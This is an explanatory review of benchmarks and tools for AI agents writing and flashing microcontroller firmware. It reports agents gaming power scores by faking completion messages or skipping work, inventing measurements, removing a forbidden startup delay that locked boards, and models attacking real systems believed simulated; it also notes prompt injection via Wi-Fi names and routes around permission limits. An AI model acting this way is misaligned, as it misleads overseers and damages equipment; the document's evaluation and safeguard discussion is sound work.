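3.3 V × 0.00625 A × 20 s ≈ 0.41 joules

The board's log showed five rounds of taking a picture and searching it for objects, followed by a completion message. A second language model checked the log and the firmware's behaviour for signs that the agent had skipped any of this work. The agent also learned from the feedback that the largest remaining spikes came from the camera and from setting up the chip's neural-network circuits. The score alone would have shown that the peak had fallen, but not what to work on next.

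### What counts as a success

Zhang and colleagues report that frontier models had 0% deployment success without hardware feedback. That figure comes from one task, the object detector on the MAX78000, at the lowest level of information. The other tasks were less extreme:

| Task | Score only | Score and documents | Documents and detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector on the MAX78000 | 0% | 3.3% | 27.5% |
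| Speech transcriber on the STM32N6 | 16.7% | 19.2% | 36.7% |
| Lower peak current on the MAX78000 | 15.9% | 38.3% | 46.7% |
| Lower energy use on the MAX78000 | 25.0% | 38.3% | 68.3% |
| Cooler ESP32-S3 at room temperature | 13.3% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Cooler ESP32-S3 on a warm surface | 10.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

The percentages are shares of iterations that produced a valid version, not of projects that succeeded. For the object detector, six models at two levels of reasoning effort made a total of 120 attempts with each level of information. None succeeded with only a score, four did with documents, and 33 did with detailed feedback. GPT-5.4 at high effort produced all four successes with documents. Because of these successes, the claim that agents fail completely without hardware feedback is too strong if it includes agents that had the documents.

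Each agent's success rate is a multiple of 10%, as one run of ten iterations would give, so the study probably has only one run for each combination of model, effort and information. The 120 attempts are not independent tests, because an agent that finds a working design can keep making small changes to it.

A valid version may also be no better than the original firmware. On the energy task, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded once with detailed feedback, and that version used 611 millijoules per inference, about two and a half times as much as the original. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 80% of its iterations with the same feedback, but its best version used slightly more energy than the original.

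For the object detector, the comparison also leaves out the chip makers' build tools. Zhang and colleagues kept them from the agents because a model that passes the tools' checks will usually run on the chip. An engineer without a board would still have the tools and their error messages. Some of the gain from detailed feedback probably came from build errors rather than physical measurements. A test with documents and build tools but no board would show how much.

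EmbeddedArena's *Hardware Setup* section describes the speech task as mainly a check that the model can deploy, without live power measurements. The power and heat tasks are better evidence about measurement.

### Passing a human expert's result

The agents that succeeded on the object detector did so quickly. The first valid version came within three iterations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed the human expert's score by the seventh. The score is a standard measure of how well a detector finds the right objects and draws accurate boxes around them. Gemini's best version scored 18.03%, compared with 14.15% for the expert. Claude Opus 4.7 also beat the expert, with 15.23% at low effort and 16.93% at high effort.

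The expert's figure is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues do not say who built the expert's model, how long it took or how many versions the expert tried. The agents could use a powerful graphics processor for up to an hour in every iteration, and an expert with the same equipment and ten attempts might have done better.

The agents also received a score on the test pictures after each version, and the researchers reported the highest score. Picking the highest of several scores on the same pictures slightly overstates how well the chosen version performs. Scoring that version on new pictures would remove this bias.

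### More measurements, but not always better results

Power use is difficult to predict from code. When Zhang and colleagues halved the MAX78000's clock speed from 60 to 30 MHz, the average current while taking a picture fell by 14.4%, but the job took twice as long. Energy use therefore rose by about 71%:

0.856 × 2 ≈ 1.71

An agent trying to save energy may slow the chip because slower chips draw less current. Measuring the energy used reveals the mistake after one attempt.

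Detailed feedback increased the average success rate on every power and heat task, but it did not always produce the best version. Claude Opus 4.7 achieved the lowest peak current, 17.64 mA, with only a score and documents, and GPT-5.4 achieved the lowest energy use with the same information. The measured score may have been enough feedback once the documents had led these agents to good clock settings.

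Some agents also misread clear evidence. On the heat tasks, the firmware had to finish its work within 60 seconds. Agents sometimes cooled the chip by slowing it so much that the firmware missed the deadline, then treated the failure as a bug in the code and kept the same approach.

Other versions made the numbers look better by leaving out work. They turned off the camera, used dummy pictures or had the completion message written straight into the program, much like the invented results on the radio bench. The second language model had to catch these versions, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked its decisions by hand.

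Some agents also disabled the board by removing the original firmware's two-second startup delay to save power, although the prompt forbade this. Without the delay, the MAX78000 can enter deep sleep too soon after starting and lock its debugging connection. The agents could not undo the lock, so a person had to reset the board by hand. The harness could have prevented this by adding the delay itself or refusing to flash any version without it.

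### An elk camera and a child's wearable

Zhang and colleagues also used the method for two devices meant for real users. The first is a camera for a farmer in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, whose crops elk often damage. The farmer's existing cameras need new batteries every month, and each costs about $10 a month to send pictures. One 200-acre field would need about 50 of them, which would cost about $500 a month. Most of the pictures would show moving plants or other animals.

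The agent compressed an elk detector to fit the MAX78000. The detector was 96.7% accurate and used 7 milliwatts on average, little enough for solar power. But elk are rare in a farmer's pictures, so even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms. If ten of 1,000 pictures contained elk, and the detector were wrong on 3.3% of pictures both with and without elk, it would correctly report about ten and raise about 33 false alarms. That would still save the farmer from sending or looking at more than 95% of the pictures.

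The researchers have not yet field-tested the whole camera. Moisture ruined the farmer's earlier cameras after a few months, and the researchers are still developing a weatherproof case for theirs. They leave long-term reliability and cost to later work.

The second device is worn on a child's head and transcribes speech sounds for research on how children learn language. It must run all day on a small battery without getting too hot against the skin. Zhang and colleagues report a feature error rate of 8.44%. This measure gives partial credit when a transcribed sound resembles the right one. The best agent in the speech benchmark had a feature error rate of 29.12% on the same chip, so the two figures probably come from different training or test data. Under a stricter measure that requires the exact sound, even that agent's error rate was about 85%.

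The published demonstration is a three-second recording of a toddler and a caregiver. The device separated their speech correctly but misidentified the first sound of both "can" and "do". The model was trained on adult speech, and young children pronounce these sounds differently. Recordings from many children would be a much better test.

### Notes from experts and notes from a model

The Duke team's benchmark, IoT-SkillsBench, contains 42 tasks, from blinking an LED in Morse code to building a safe with a keypad and display. The researchers tested them on an Arduino Mega, an ESP32-S3 board and an Arduino Nano running Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. They used 23 kinds of sensors, switches and other parts.

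Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the firmware under three conditions: without notes, with notes from a newer Claude model, and with notes from human experts. This gave 378 combinations of task, board and notes. The agent attempted each one five times but never saw the results, so it could not learn from its failures. A person flashed the firmware and watched the hardware, which took about 100 hours in all.

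| Notes | Correct on the first attempt | Correct at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 of 126 (69%) | 101 of 126 (80%) |
| Written by a model | 84 of 126 (67%) | 95 of 126 (75%) |
| Written by experts | 120 of 126 (95%) | 124 of 126 (98%) |

One attempt with the experts' notes was more reliable than five attempts without notes. The notes written by the model were the longest but gave no overall benefit. On Zephyr tasks involving communication between chips, they reduced correct first attempts from 10 to 4 out of 16. The researchers suspect that such notes reinforce the model's mistaken assumptions about a board.

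Of the 39 first attempts that failed without notes, 28 compiled and loaded normally but behaved incorrectly. Many such faults are configuration errors, in which a program uses valid commands with the wrong settings for the hardware.

An LED, for example, may light when its pin is at a high voltage or a low one, depending on the wiring. Zephyr records this in a hardware description file, so the program only has to switch the LED "on". If the program also corrects for the wiring, the two corrections cancel and the LED stays dark, but neither the compiler nor the flashing tool reports an error.

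The experts warn about this mistake in a few lines of their notes. In another note, they tell the agent to catch very short signals with an interrupt, which makes the chip respond at once, instead of checking the pin repeatedly. A program that checks every 20 milliseconds would miss a 5-millisecond pulse three times out of four, but it might still pass a quick test by chance.

The comparison favours the experts because, before writing their notes, they saw the model's failed programs for the same tasks, the compiler's errors and what the boards had done. The model had to write its notes from memory. The experts' notes therefore contained hardware feedback as well as expertise, even though the agent received no such feedback while it worked.

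To separate the two, the researchers could give a model the same failed programs and results and ask it to write the notes. They could then test both sets of notes on new tasks, since notes based on past failures may help less with unfamiliar tasks. Two combinations remained unsolved even with the experts' notes. One connected a 5-volt clock module to a 3.3-volt board, a fault that no firmware could fix. In the other, the task did not specify which direction of turning a knob counted as clockwise.

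### Automatic choice of libraries

An expert's note takes time to write, and there are thousands of parts. *AutoEmbed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gets some of this knowledge from software libraries, packages of ready-made code that programs use to control sensors and displays. Arduino's catalogue has more than 7,000 libraries. The user names the board and parts, lists which pins connect them and describes the task.

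AutoEmbed searches for libraries for each part and scores the first five results:

score = (name match + 0.1 × version score + 0.1 × compatibility) × compatibility

The version score is higher for libraries with more releases. Compatibility is 1 if the library supports the board and 0 if it doesn't, so an incompatible library gets a total score of 0. A compatible library with a name match of 0.7 and a version score of 0.5 gets 0.85. AutoEmbed then extracts the library's commands and examples of their use, and gives the model only those relevant to the task.

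The rest of the work runs in two loops. In the first, the model corrects its program until it compiles. In the second, AutoEmbed flashes the program onto the board, and a language model checks the messages the board prints. The system removes these messages from the final version of the program.

Yang and colleagues tested AutoEmbed with GPT-4o on 355 tasks, using four boards and 71 kinds of parts. AutoEmbed made 95.7% of library calls correctly and completed 86.5% of tasks. The completion rate is lower because a task needs several correct calls. If calls succeeded independently, three would all be correct only about 88% of the time.

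GPT-4o completed 56.4% of the tasks when prompted directly, and 64.6% with Englhardt and colleagues' method, in which a person passes the compiler's messages to the model. AutoEmbed did worst on tasks with communication parts, completing 76.1% of them.

These rates are not directly comparable with the Duke results. Yang and colleagues judge completion by whether the program's library calls match those a person used for the task, while the Duke evaluator watched the device. A program can make the same calls as the person and still fail because of a loose wire, or work well with different calls.

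The second loop has a related weakness, because the model writes both the program and the messages used to check it. In the paper's example, the program should turn on an LED above 30°C, but the published code sets the pin low and logs "LED turned ON". The checker finds the mistake because the accompanying log shows the LED as off, but the published code would not have produced that log. Its message would have looked correct while the LED stayed dark. A light sensor connected to another board would catch the fault, as Englhardt and colleagues' second sensor did.

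### Feedback, knowledge and the choice of model

*Embedded Arena* gives the clearest evidence about feedback because it gave the same models the same documents and tested them with and without feedback. Even with feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash never succeeded on the object detector at either effort level, while Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort succeeded in 80% of its iterations.

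The Duke study gives better evidence about the effect of knowledge because the model stayed the same and received no feedback. It suggests that a few relevant warnings can help more than a large amount of text. The manuals in *Embedded Arena* barely improved results on either model-compression task, but those tasks are much harder than lighting an LED, so the contrast may exaggerate the value of short notes.

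AutoEmbed's tests show that its loops and library knowledge each helped, but its feedback was compiler output and the program's own messages. The three systems also used older models than LoopHIL did. Newer models may already contain more of what the experts wrote down, but handling unfamiliar boards and faulty wiring will still require some evidence from the hardware.

Models may also need to know a language well before they can use feedback on their code. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) tested three models on code for speeding up computation. Over five rounds of feedback, the share of correct programs generally rose in CUDA, a widely used language for graphics processors, but fell in TVM IR, a less familiar format.

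If microcontrollers follow the same pattern, an agent working with an obscure chip could get worse as it responds to each failure. In that case, an owner who sees several failed versions in a row should find a working example for that chip before allowing more attempts. On the MAX78000, successful agents usually started with a simple version that ran and changed it cautiously, while unsuccessful ones often tried to build a more accurate model before they had anything working on the board.

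## Rehearsal on simulated boards

Testing agents on physical boards is slow. In the Duke study of expert notes, a person spent just over three minutes on each attempt, flashing the board and watching it. Testing can also ruin the hardware, because flash memory wears out after a limited number of erasures and some mistakes are permanent. On a simulated board, an agent can repeat a dangerous procedure as often as necessary and discard failed attempts.

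### Practising a permanent change

Setting an eFuse in one of Espressif's chips is permanent. Espressif's *QEMU Emulator* describes the company's version of QEMU, an open-source program that imitates a processor closely enough to run software written for it. The emulated chip keeps its fuses in an ordinary file, so a developer who sets the wrong fuse can go back to an earlier copy of the file and try again.

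In *Trying out ESP32-C3's security features using QEMU*, Patil rehearses a procedure that sets many fuses at once. When the emulated chip first starts, it permanently turns on signature checks, encrypts its storage and disables its wired debugging connection. Afterwards, the usual tool can no longer read the fuses. On a real chip, a developer who then lost the signing key could never install new firmware.

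The rehearsal is useful only if the emulated chip matches the real one. Patil has to enter the chip's revision number in the fuse file by hand, and an agent that entered the wrong number could repeat the mistake Pardee's agents made with the tablet's system image.

### An early benchmark in a web browser

*EmbedAgent* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) used a simulator to grade programs. It gave ten models 126 small jobs involving lights, buttons, digit displays and motors. Each model submitted one answer per job, and a bot ran it in Wokwi, a browser-based circuit simulator. The bot pressed the virtual buttons and checked what the other parts did. The models could not use Wokwi themselves, so they could not rehearse.

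The best model, DeepSeek-R1, completed 55.6% of the jobs when it received a wiring plan and 50.0% when it also had to design the circuit. Converting Arduino programs to Espressif's own programming framework was harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on that task, at 29.4%. All ten models tested are now well out of date.

Many of the errors were ones that no compiler reports. One program used the same pattern of lit segments for the digits 0 and 9. Another counted a new button press every 150 milliseconds while the button was down, so a slow press could count twice. When Xu and colleagues let DeepSeek-R1 correct its converted programs using the compiler's error messages, the number with syntax errors fell from 43 to 4, but the number that worked rose only from 27 to 35.

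Wokwi ran over the internet, and network delays could disturb the checks. Every state the bot had to check therefore lasted at least two seconds, which ruled out testing anything faster.

### Sensors and buttons that the agent controls

In November, *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) described a simulator that agents can use while they work. Most of the team is at Duke, and several members had also worked on the study of expert notes.

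The agent compiles its program, and EmbedGym runs the same file that would go onto a physical board. EmbedGym imitates four microcontrollers and 41 kinds of sensors, displays and other parts. A circuit simulator calculates the voltages between them, and virtual phones and servers respond over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

The agent controls all this with three commands. "Set" changes a physical quantity such as temperature, "do" triggers an event such as a button press, and "read" returns the state of a part, such as the text on a display. Each command specifies a time, and EmbedGym pauses the emulated processor at that moment to carry it out, so a slow computer does not affect the timing.

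One task shows why control over the inputs matters. The program had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light every second, but the agent had set one control bit wrong, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode. The program reported an ultraviolet level of zero, which is normal indoors, so an agent that only read the program's messages would have accepted it. With EmbedGym, the agent set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500, still got a reading of zero, and found the wrong bit.

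### Building and checking the virtual parts

Agents wrote most of EmbedGym's device models. For each part, one agent collected datasheets, photographs and open-source drivers, and a person picked the right ones. A second agent turned these into a specification, which a person approved. A third agent then wrote the model.

Zhao and colleagues gave the testing to an agent that could not see the model's code, so that one misunderstanding would not enter both the model and its tests. The agent wrote tests from the specification and ran the unmodified open-source drivers against the model. These drivers already worked with real parts, so they provided evidence that did not come from an agent. A language model from a different company then reviewed the results.

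Agents also wrote the 598 tasks and their hidden tests, and other agents tried to solve the tasks without seeing the tests. After each failure, an agent decided whether the solver, the test or the device model was at fault. In a trial of the process on 16 parts, 52 of the 58 corrections on the first board were to the tests. Some tests had passed programs with hard-coded answers, and others had required unreasonably exact timing. Finally, a person wired up a physical circuit and confirmed that a reference program worked on it. People spent an average of 4.6 minutes on each task.

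### Pass rates for eight models

Each of eight models attempted every task under three conditions, for a total of 14,352 runs. In the first condition, the agent could use only the compiler. In the second, it could also run the program and read its messages. In the third, it had full control of the simulator. A program passed only if it met every hidden check at the right time.

| Model | Passed with the compiler only | Passed with full control of the simulator |
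|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 96% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72% | 82% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 65% | 79% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 61% | 76% |
| **All models** | **80%** | **89%** |

When the agents had only the compiler, 99.7% of runs produced a program that compiled, but about a fifth of those programs failed the hidden checks. Adding the simulator raised Nemotron's pass rate on Zephyr from 27% to 58%, the largest single gain.

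The ranking of the top models is less reliable than the gains. GPT-6.1 Sol came first, but it also wrote the specifications, device models and tasks, so it might have an advantage if it reads an ambiguous datasheet the same way each time. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is also only about one percentage point.

Letting the agent run its program and read the messages, without changing any inputs, raised the overall pass rate by only 0.9 points. It fixed 7.1% of the tasks and broke 6.1%. Zhao and colleagues blame constant readings that mislead the agent. Chance probably explains some of the changes too, because each model made only one attempt per task in each condition. A second round with only the compiler would show how many task results change without new feedback.

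Controlling the inputs helped most clearly with parts that produce a varying voltage, such as knobs and some temperature sensors. On these tasks, reading the messages fixed 29% of the earlier failures, while full control fixed 83%.

The simulator can also substitute for a more expensive model. GPT-6 Luna with full control passed 89.0% of tasks at a model cost of about a quarter of a cent per task, while Grok 4.6 with only the compiler passed 89.5% at 7.5 cents per task.

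Even with full control, the agents failed about one task in nine. Zhao and colleagues examined 501 of these failures. In 43%, the agent overlooked a fault that was visible in output it had requested. In another 35%, the agent tried normal inputs but never the one that would have exposed the fault.

### When the agent writes its own tests

An agent's choice of tests matters even more when the agent also decides whether its program is finished. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (October 2026), García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues gave agents a plain-text description of a controller. The agents wrote both the firmware and the tests, and decided whether the program was finished.

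The firmware ran on an emulated ESP32 connected to a simulation of the equipment it controlled, such as a tank, a heated chamber or a pressure vessel. Each command from the firmware changed the state of the equipment, which changed the next sensor reading. The simulation let the agent learn without the risk of real equipment overflowing or overheating. Each program had to pass hidden tests of its logic and then control the simulated equipment correctly in hidden scenarios, with no partial credit.

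In the easiest of the five tasks, a pump fills a tank. The pump must start when the level drops below 30 and stop when it rises above 80. Between those levels, it must keep doing whatever it was doing. It must also stop if no valid reading arrives for a second. An agent might test levels of 20 and 90, see both tests pass, and submit a program that wrongly stops the pump at 50. García-Carrasco and colleagues call such results "false greens".

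Adding a test at 50 may not help. If the agent took the description to mean that the pump should be off between 30 and 80, its test will check that the pump is off, and the faulty program will pass.

Seven models attempted each task three times with each of four levels of feedback, for a total of 420 runs. Adding up the published results for each level gives:

| Feedback available to the agent | All models, of 105 runs | GPT-5.4, of 15 | GPT-5.4 mini, of 15 | Qwen3.5-27B, of 15 |
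|---|---|---|---|---|
| One submission, no testing tools supplied | 37 | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| One submission after the agent's own tests | 39 | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Pass or fail after each submission | 48 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Details of the hidden failures | 56 | 14 | 11 | 12 |

The agents' own tests added only two passes in 105 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. Seeing results from the hidden tests helped more, but some of that gain came from being allowed to submit again, because an agent told only that it failed can try something else without knowing what was wrong.

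How often an agent ran its tests was a poor guide to success. When agents relied on their own tests, those using the small Qwen3.5-9B ran them an average of 38.5 times per attempt and passed 2 of 15 attempts, while those using GPT-5.4 ran them 2.6 times and passed 14.

These results are weak evidence for exact rankings, because the researchers calculate that with 15 runs per model they can reliably detect only differences of at least about 45 percentage points. GPT-5.4 was also well behind the best models by October. In the hardest task, the controller had to filter water until it was clear, let it settle, drain it, and start again if the water became cloudy along the way. GPT-5.4 failed this task once in three attempts with its own tests, and no other model passed it in this condition.

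It is better for someone else to write the tests from the same description without seeing the program, as the testing agent did for EmbedGym's device models. The programmer and the tester could still both misread an ambiguous sentence, so the owner should compare the expected results with what the device is supposed to do, which takes a few minutes for the pump.

### What a 92.4% repair rate measures

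The choice of tests also affects how to interpret the security result in *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (Abtahi and Azim, 2025). Abtahi and Azim had GPT-4 write firmware that handled sensors and network messages, and ran it in QEMU. They looked for flaws by fuzzing, which sends random or malformed input to a program, and by static analysis, which examines code without running it. GPT-4 then wrote repairs, and they tested the firmware again.

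GPT-4's reported "vulnerability remediation rate" (vulnerabilities fixed divided by vulnerabilities identified) was 92.4% with the help of three specialised agents and 67.3% alone. The "37.3% improvement" in the paper's abstract is therefore a relative increase, equal to about 25 percentage points.

The repair rate covers only vulnerabilities that the tests found, so it doesn't measure how secure the finished firmware is. If a program has 200 flaws, the tests find 100 and the agents repair 92, the repair rate is 92% but 108 flaws remain. Abtahi and Azim also report 93.2% detection accuracy, but that figure includes safe code correctly identified as safe, so it isn't the share of flaws found.

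The researchers' detection method is likely to miss flaws. Their fuzzing script sent inputs to the program and searched its log for signs of trouble, such as the word "overflow" or a missed deadline. They had not yet added tools to measure how much of the code the inputs reached. A flaw that corrupts memory without writing anything to the log could go unnoticed, and a bad repair might remove the message but leave the flaw.

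The "worst-case" execution time of 8.6 milliseconds has a similar limit, because it is the longest time observed in the tests, and a rarer combination of events could take longer. The tests also ran in an emulator, which Abtahi and Azim acknowledge cannot fully reproduce the timing of a real device.

### What a simulated board leaves out

To test how well EmbedGym matches real hardware, Zhao and colleagues chose 60 of the agents' programs, half of which had passed in the simulator, and ran them on physical boards. The results agreed for 59, including all 30 that had passed. This is strong evidence for the parts they tested, but it does not rule out occasional false passes. If one in ten passing programs failed on real hardware, a sample of 30 would still show no failures about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

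EmbedGym and the physical board gave different results in only one case, which involved an electronic compass. According to the datasheet, the compass chip holds its old readings until a program has read all three axes. One agent's program read only two, so its heading froze in EmbedGym and the program failed. EmbedGym had simulated the datasheet's chip correctly, but the physical board had a compatible clone without this restriction, so the program worked there. A cheap compass module may contain either chip.

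Simulated tests may also miss faults during start-up. An ESP32-S3 takes 402 to 502 milliseconds to reach the user's program, while the simplest boards take about four microseconds. EmbedGym starts its clock when the user's program begins, so that one test can suit every board, but it could then miss a motor that twitches in the half-second before. García-Carrasco and colleagues list start-up effects, unsteady sensor readings and communication delays among the things that only real hardware can fully reveal. Their simulated equipment always responds identically to the same commands, so a program that passes may still fail when the readings are noisy.

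Wiring faults are harder to simulate because they are usually differences between the plan and the actual circuit. EmbedGym's circuit simulator can reveal an unconnected input or a badly chosen resistor if the fault is in the circuit description, but not a wire that the owner has put in the wrong hole. In the closed-loop benchmark, sensor readings reach the program as lines of text such as "SENSE LEVEL 25", which leaves out the electrical connection.

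A simulator can also include hardware that the real board lacks. Espressif's emulator has a virtual display for testing graphics, but the real ESP32 has no such display. A program written for that display could work in the emulator but show nothing on the board.

Errors like this are a particular problem with agents, because an agent may revise its program until the simulator accepts it. If a simulated sensor accepts a command that the real one rejects, the agent has no reason to look for the correct command. EmbedGym's builders found several emulator faults when reference programs that worked on one simulated board failed on another. This method detects overly strict simulators more easily than overly lenient ones, because a lenient simulator doesn't make a good program fail. The final program therefore has to run on the physical board, where the agent or the owner can check start-up, voltages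 and timing that could not be checked in rehearsal.

### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

The opposite mistake is to treat a real system as a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Some of the models explained away strong evidence that the systems were real, and Anthropic suggests that training in so many simulations may bias models towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure. An agent could make the same mistake with a circuit board, because it may practise on a simulated board and then be given a real one that takes the same commands, as EmbedGym's design allows. The harness should therefore record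 which boards are real and block irreversible steps on them unless they are approved, whatever the agent believes. Anthropic did not test how often an agent would mistake a real board for a simulated one, and the rate can't be inferred from these cases, because the models had been asked to carry out attacks and lacked the safeguards of Anthropic's released models. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

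## Flashing tools built for agents

The tool that writes the firmware is a natural place for such a block. Most flashing tools were designed when a person read their output, so they show a progress bar, print errors in English and leave the next decision to the reader. Several developers have now published tools for agents. Some of these tools make the result of a flash easier for a program to interpret, while others limit what an agent can do to the board.

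### One cycle with Esparagus

Espressif maintains esptool, the standard program for flashing its chips. *esparagus*, an article by the embedded systems developer Sosnowski, describes an alternative called Esparagus, which is meant to handle the chip exactly as esptool does but reports the results in a form that other programs can use. The article appears on Espressif's site with a disclaimer that the company has not verified it.

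The main command flashes a board and then monitors its startup. The agent supplies the firmware file, the address to write it to, text the firmware should print once running, such as "boot complete", and a deadline, such as 30 seconds.

Esparagus identifies the chip and loads a small helper program into its temporary memory. It then sends the firmware in blocks and uses hashes to check that each block arrived intact. In Sosnowski's sample log, this takes about five seconds for one megabyte. Esparagus then restarts the chip and reads the new firmware's messages over the serial connection.

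When the command ends, it returns an exit code, a number that other programs can use to check the result. The code is 0 if the expected text appears in time and 32 if Esparagus detects a crash first. For a crash, a separate record gives the type, such as a watchdog reset (a timer restarts the chip because its program has stopped responding) or a brownout (the supply voltage falls too low).

Esparagus can also save a report that lists each stage, how long it took, what failed and, for some failures, what to try next. In Sosnowski's example, the helper program does not start, and the report recommends a slower method that works without it. The other next steps in this table are illustrations:

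| Exit code | Meaning | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The expected text appeared | Test what the firmware is supposed to do |
| 11 | The chip did not respond | Check the cable and whether the chip is ready to receive firmware |
| 13 | A read, write or erase failed, or the hashes differed | Retry once, then check the connection |
| 14 | The helper program did not start | Retry without it |
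| 15 | Another program is using the port | Close that program and leave the firmware alone |
| 31 | The expected text did not appear in time | Check the serial settings, then the firmware |
| 32, watchdog | The program stopped responding | Look for code that waits forever |
| 32, brownout | The supply voltage fell too low | Ask the owner to check the cable and power supply |

Knowing the type of crash can save an agent a lot of work. An agent that knows only that the board crashed might rewrite good firmware several times when the fault is a weak USB cable.

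### Why a fixed code is safer than a log

Sosnowski points out that scripts often search an error message for a particular phrase and break when somebody changes the wording. TinyUSB's check for hung chips has this weakness. A language model copes better with new wording, but it may interpret the same log differently on different occasions. Suppose a model misreads 2% of logs. Over 30 cycles, the chance of at least one misreading is:

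1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

A fixed classifier can also be wrong, but it makes the same mistake every time, so its developer can find and correct it for everyone.

The harness can also act on a code without calling the model. It might stop after three crashes in a row, or block a restart after a failed write to the bootloader. A code is also safer to read than a log, which may contain hostile text. Some devices log the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, and a neighbour could put an instruction to the agent in a network's name. A number from a fixed list can't carry an instruction, but an agent that then reads the log is still exposed.

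The crash detectors presumably look for known messages, so a crash that prints nothing would end as a timeout, with code 31. Healthy firmware could produce the same code if the agent chose the wrong serial speed, because the text would arrive garbled. This mistake is easy to make, since a board may receive firmware at one speed and print messages at another. Because the code doesn't distinguish these cases, the full log is worth saving too.

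### What exit code 0 leaves open

Exit code 0 shows that the chip received the file and that the expected text appeared before the deadline. But the agent usually writes the firmware that prints the text, and that firmware can print "boot complete" before any sensor has started. Some agents in *Embedded Arena* faked the message.

*Giving Claude Code a Logic Analyser* (Molloy, 2026) lists four conditions for a successful change. The edit must reach the right file, the build must use that file, the board must run that build, and the change must have its intended effect on the board. Esparagus can confirm that the board received the file the agent chose, but not that the file contains the latest edit. The harness could check this by compiling a new random number into each build and waiting for the board to print it, since an old build would not contain that number.

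Molloy, a professor at Dublin City University, tests the fourth condition with a small measuring instrument connected to the board's pins. Claude Code's harness compares the readings with expected values Molloy recorded beforehand, and does not let the agent finish until every build has been measured. In one evening, the measurements caught two builds in which the agent's changes had not worked as intended. Both builds could easily have passed a check for "boot complete".

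One wrong value in a control register can make a chip miss signals, but only under load, and the compiler gives no warning (O'Shei, 2026, *Texas Instruments grounds coding agents in silicon docs*). Texas Instruments is adding agents to its programming software, and these agents draw on the company's manuals and libraries. O'Shei thinks this addresses the main cause of bad firmware, but also wants a simple way to feed test-bench measurements back to the model.

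Detecting intermittent faults requires repeated tests. If firmware crashes on one start in ten, a single start will look clean 90% of the time. The chance of missing the fault falls below 5% only after 29 starts (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

An agent that checks only the exit code can also easily miss warnings. Esparagus can replace esptool in existing build scripts, but it ignores a few options that set the type, speed and size of the flash memory. It prints a warning and continues, so a flash could end with exit code 0 but without the settings the agent requested.

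Sosnowski has tested the whole process on only one of the nine supported chips, the ESP32-P4, and has tested detection and backup on a second, the ESP32-C5. The other seven are untested, but they rely on code they share with those two, so it is reasonable to expect them to work. Sosnowski still recommends esptool and its companion programs for production work that involves permanent steps.

Esparagus includes some protection. It can read eFuses but by design cannot set them, and it can copy a board's entire flash memory before an automated loop starts writing. It can also find a section of memory by name, using the map stored on the chip, so the agent doesn't have to calculate an address. It can still erase a section that the owner needs, and the owner or the harness must decide which commands an agent may run.

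### Permissions outside the agent's workspace

*Agentic HIL*, an open-source package (version 0.28.0, released 22 November 2026), uses a configuration file to control what an agent can do with hardware. The operator, who is responsible for the bench, keeps the file outside the agent's working folder. The file lists the devices on the bench and the permissions granted for each, such as flashing, resetting or writing to a serial port. If the agent names an unlisted device, the package rejects the request before opening a connection.

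The agent can reduce its own permissions through the package's tools but cannot add to them. The operator adds permissions with a separate command. Each command to a debug probe has a time limit, 60 seconds by default, so a frozen probe can't block the bench indefinitely.

How strict this is depends on the starting configuration, which the agent can generate itself from the attached hardware. According to *Agentic HIL*, the generated file grants every permission except those for erasing a whole chip and sending raw commands to the debugger. The package blocks flashing while either permission is enabled. Both exceptions are sensible, but an owner who never opens the file has in effect approved everything else.

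The package keeps a record of every hardware action. If the record breaks, the package quarantines the bench, blocking further hardware commands until the operator deals with the problem. Some quarantines end only after someone physically checks the board. Under the tool descriptions in Glama's *agentic-hil*, an entry in a directory of tools for agents, the agent must ask the operator about the board, pass on the answer word for word and never invent one. That last rule is only an instruction, and agents on the radio bench invented measurements, so it would be safer for the operator to type the confirmation directly into the package.

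These tools can also return "ok" when an operation hasn't had its intended result. For a message sent on a CAN bus, a network that connects controllers in cars and machines, "ok" means that the adapter accepted the message, not that any device acknowledged it. A serial read that never finds the expected text also returns "ok" and records the missing match in a separate field. The tool descriptions explain this clearly, but an agent may check only the "ok" field.

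All of these features are documented, but the test results on the project's page are more modest. In a recorded demonstration, an agent sets up a new project, makes a board print "Hello World", and runs its saved test twice. The second run uses a deliberately wrong expected text and fails as it should, which shows that the test doesn't pass regardless of what the board does. The developers also run automated tests on Linux, macOS and Windows.

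The demonstration doesn't show how well the limits work when an agent has a reason to get around them. An agent that can run any command on the same computer might start the flashing program directly or use the operator's command to grant itself permissions. A trial could give agents tasks they can finish only with a forbidden action, as Uppala did with ordinary software tools, and count how often they reach the hardware.

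Connecting the board to a second computer would close most of these routes. The package supports this setup. The agent submits a test plan and firmware over the network but cannot change what the bench allows. But the shared bench has no authentication, so anyone on the network can submit a plan.

### A drone and a tireless intern

Bitcraze's *Embedded development with AI agents* describes a simpler tool for the Crazyflie, a small drone the company makes. Before building the tool, its developer had been copying logs to an agent by hand and describing what the hardware did. Earlier experiments with development boards suggested that an agent could work largely alone if it could flash the firmware, read its messages and reset the board. The Crazyflie tool also reads and changes settings, and streams values from the drone while it runs.

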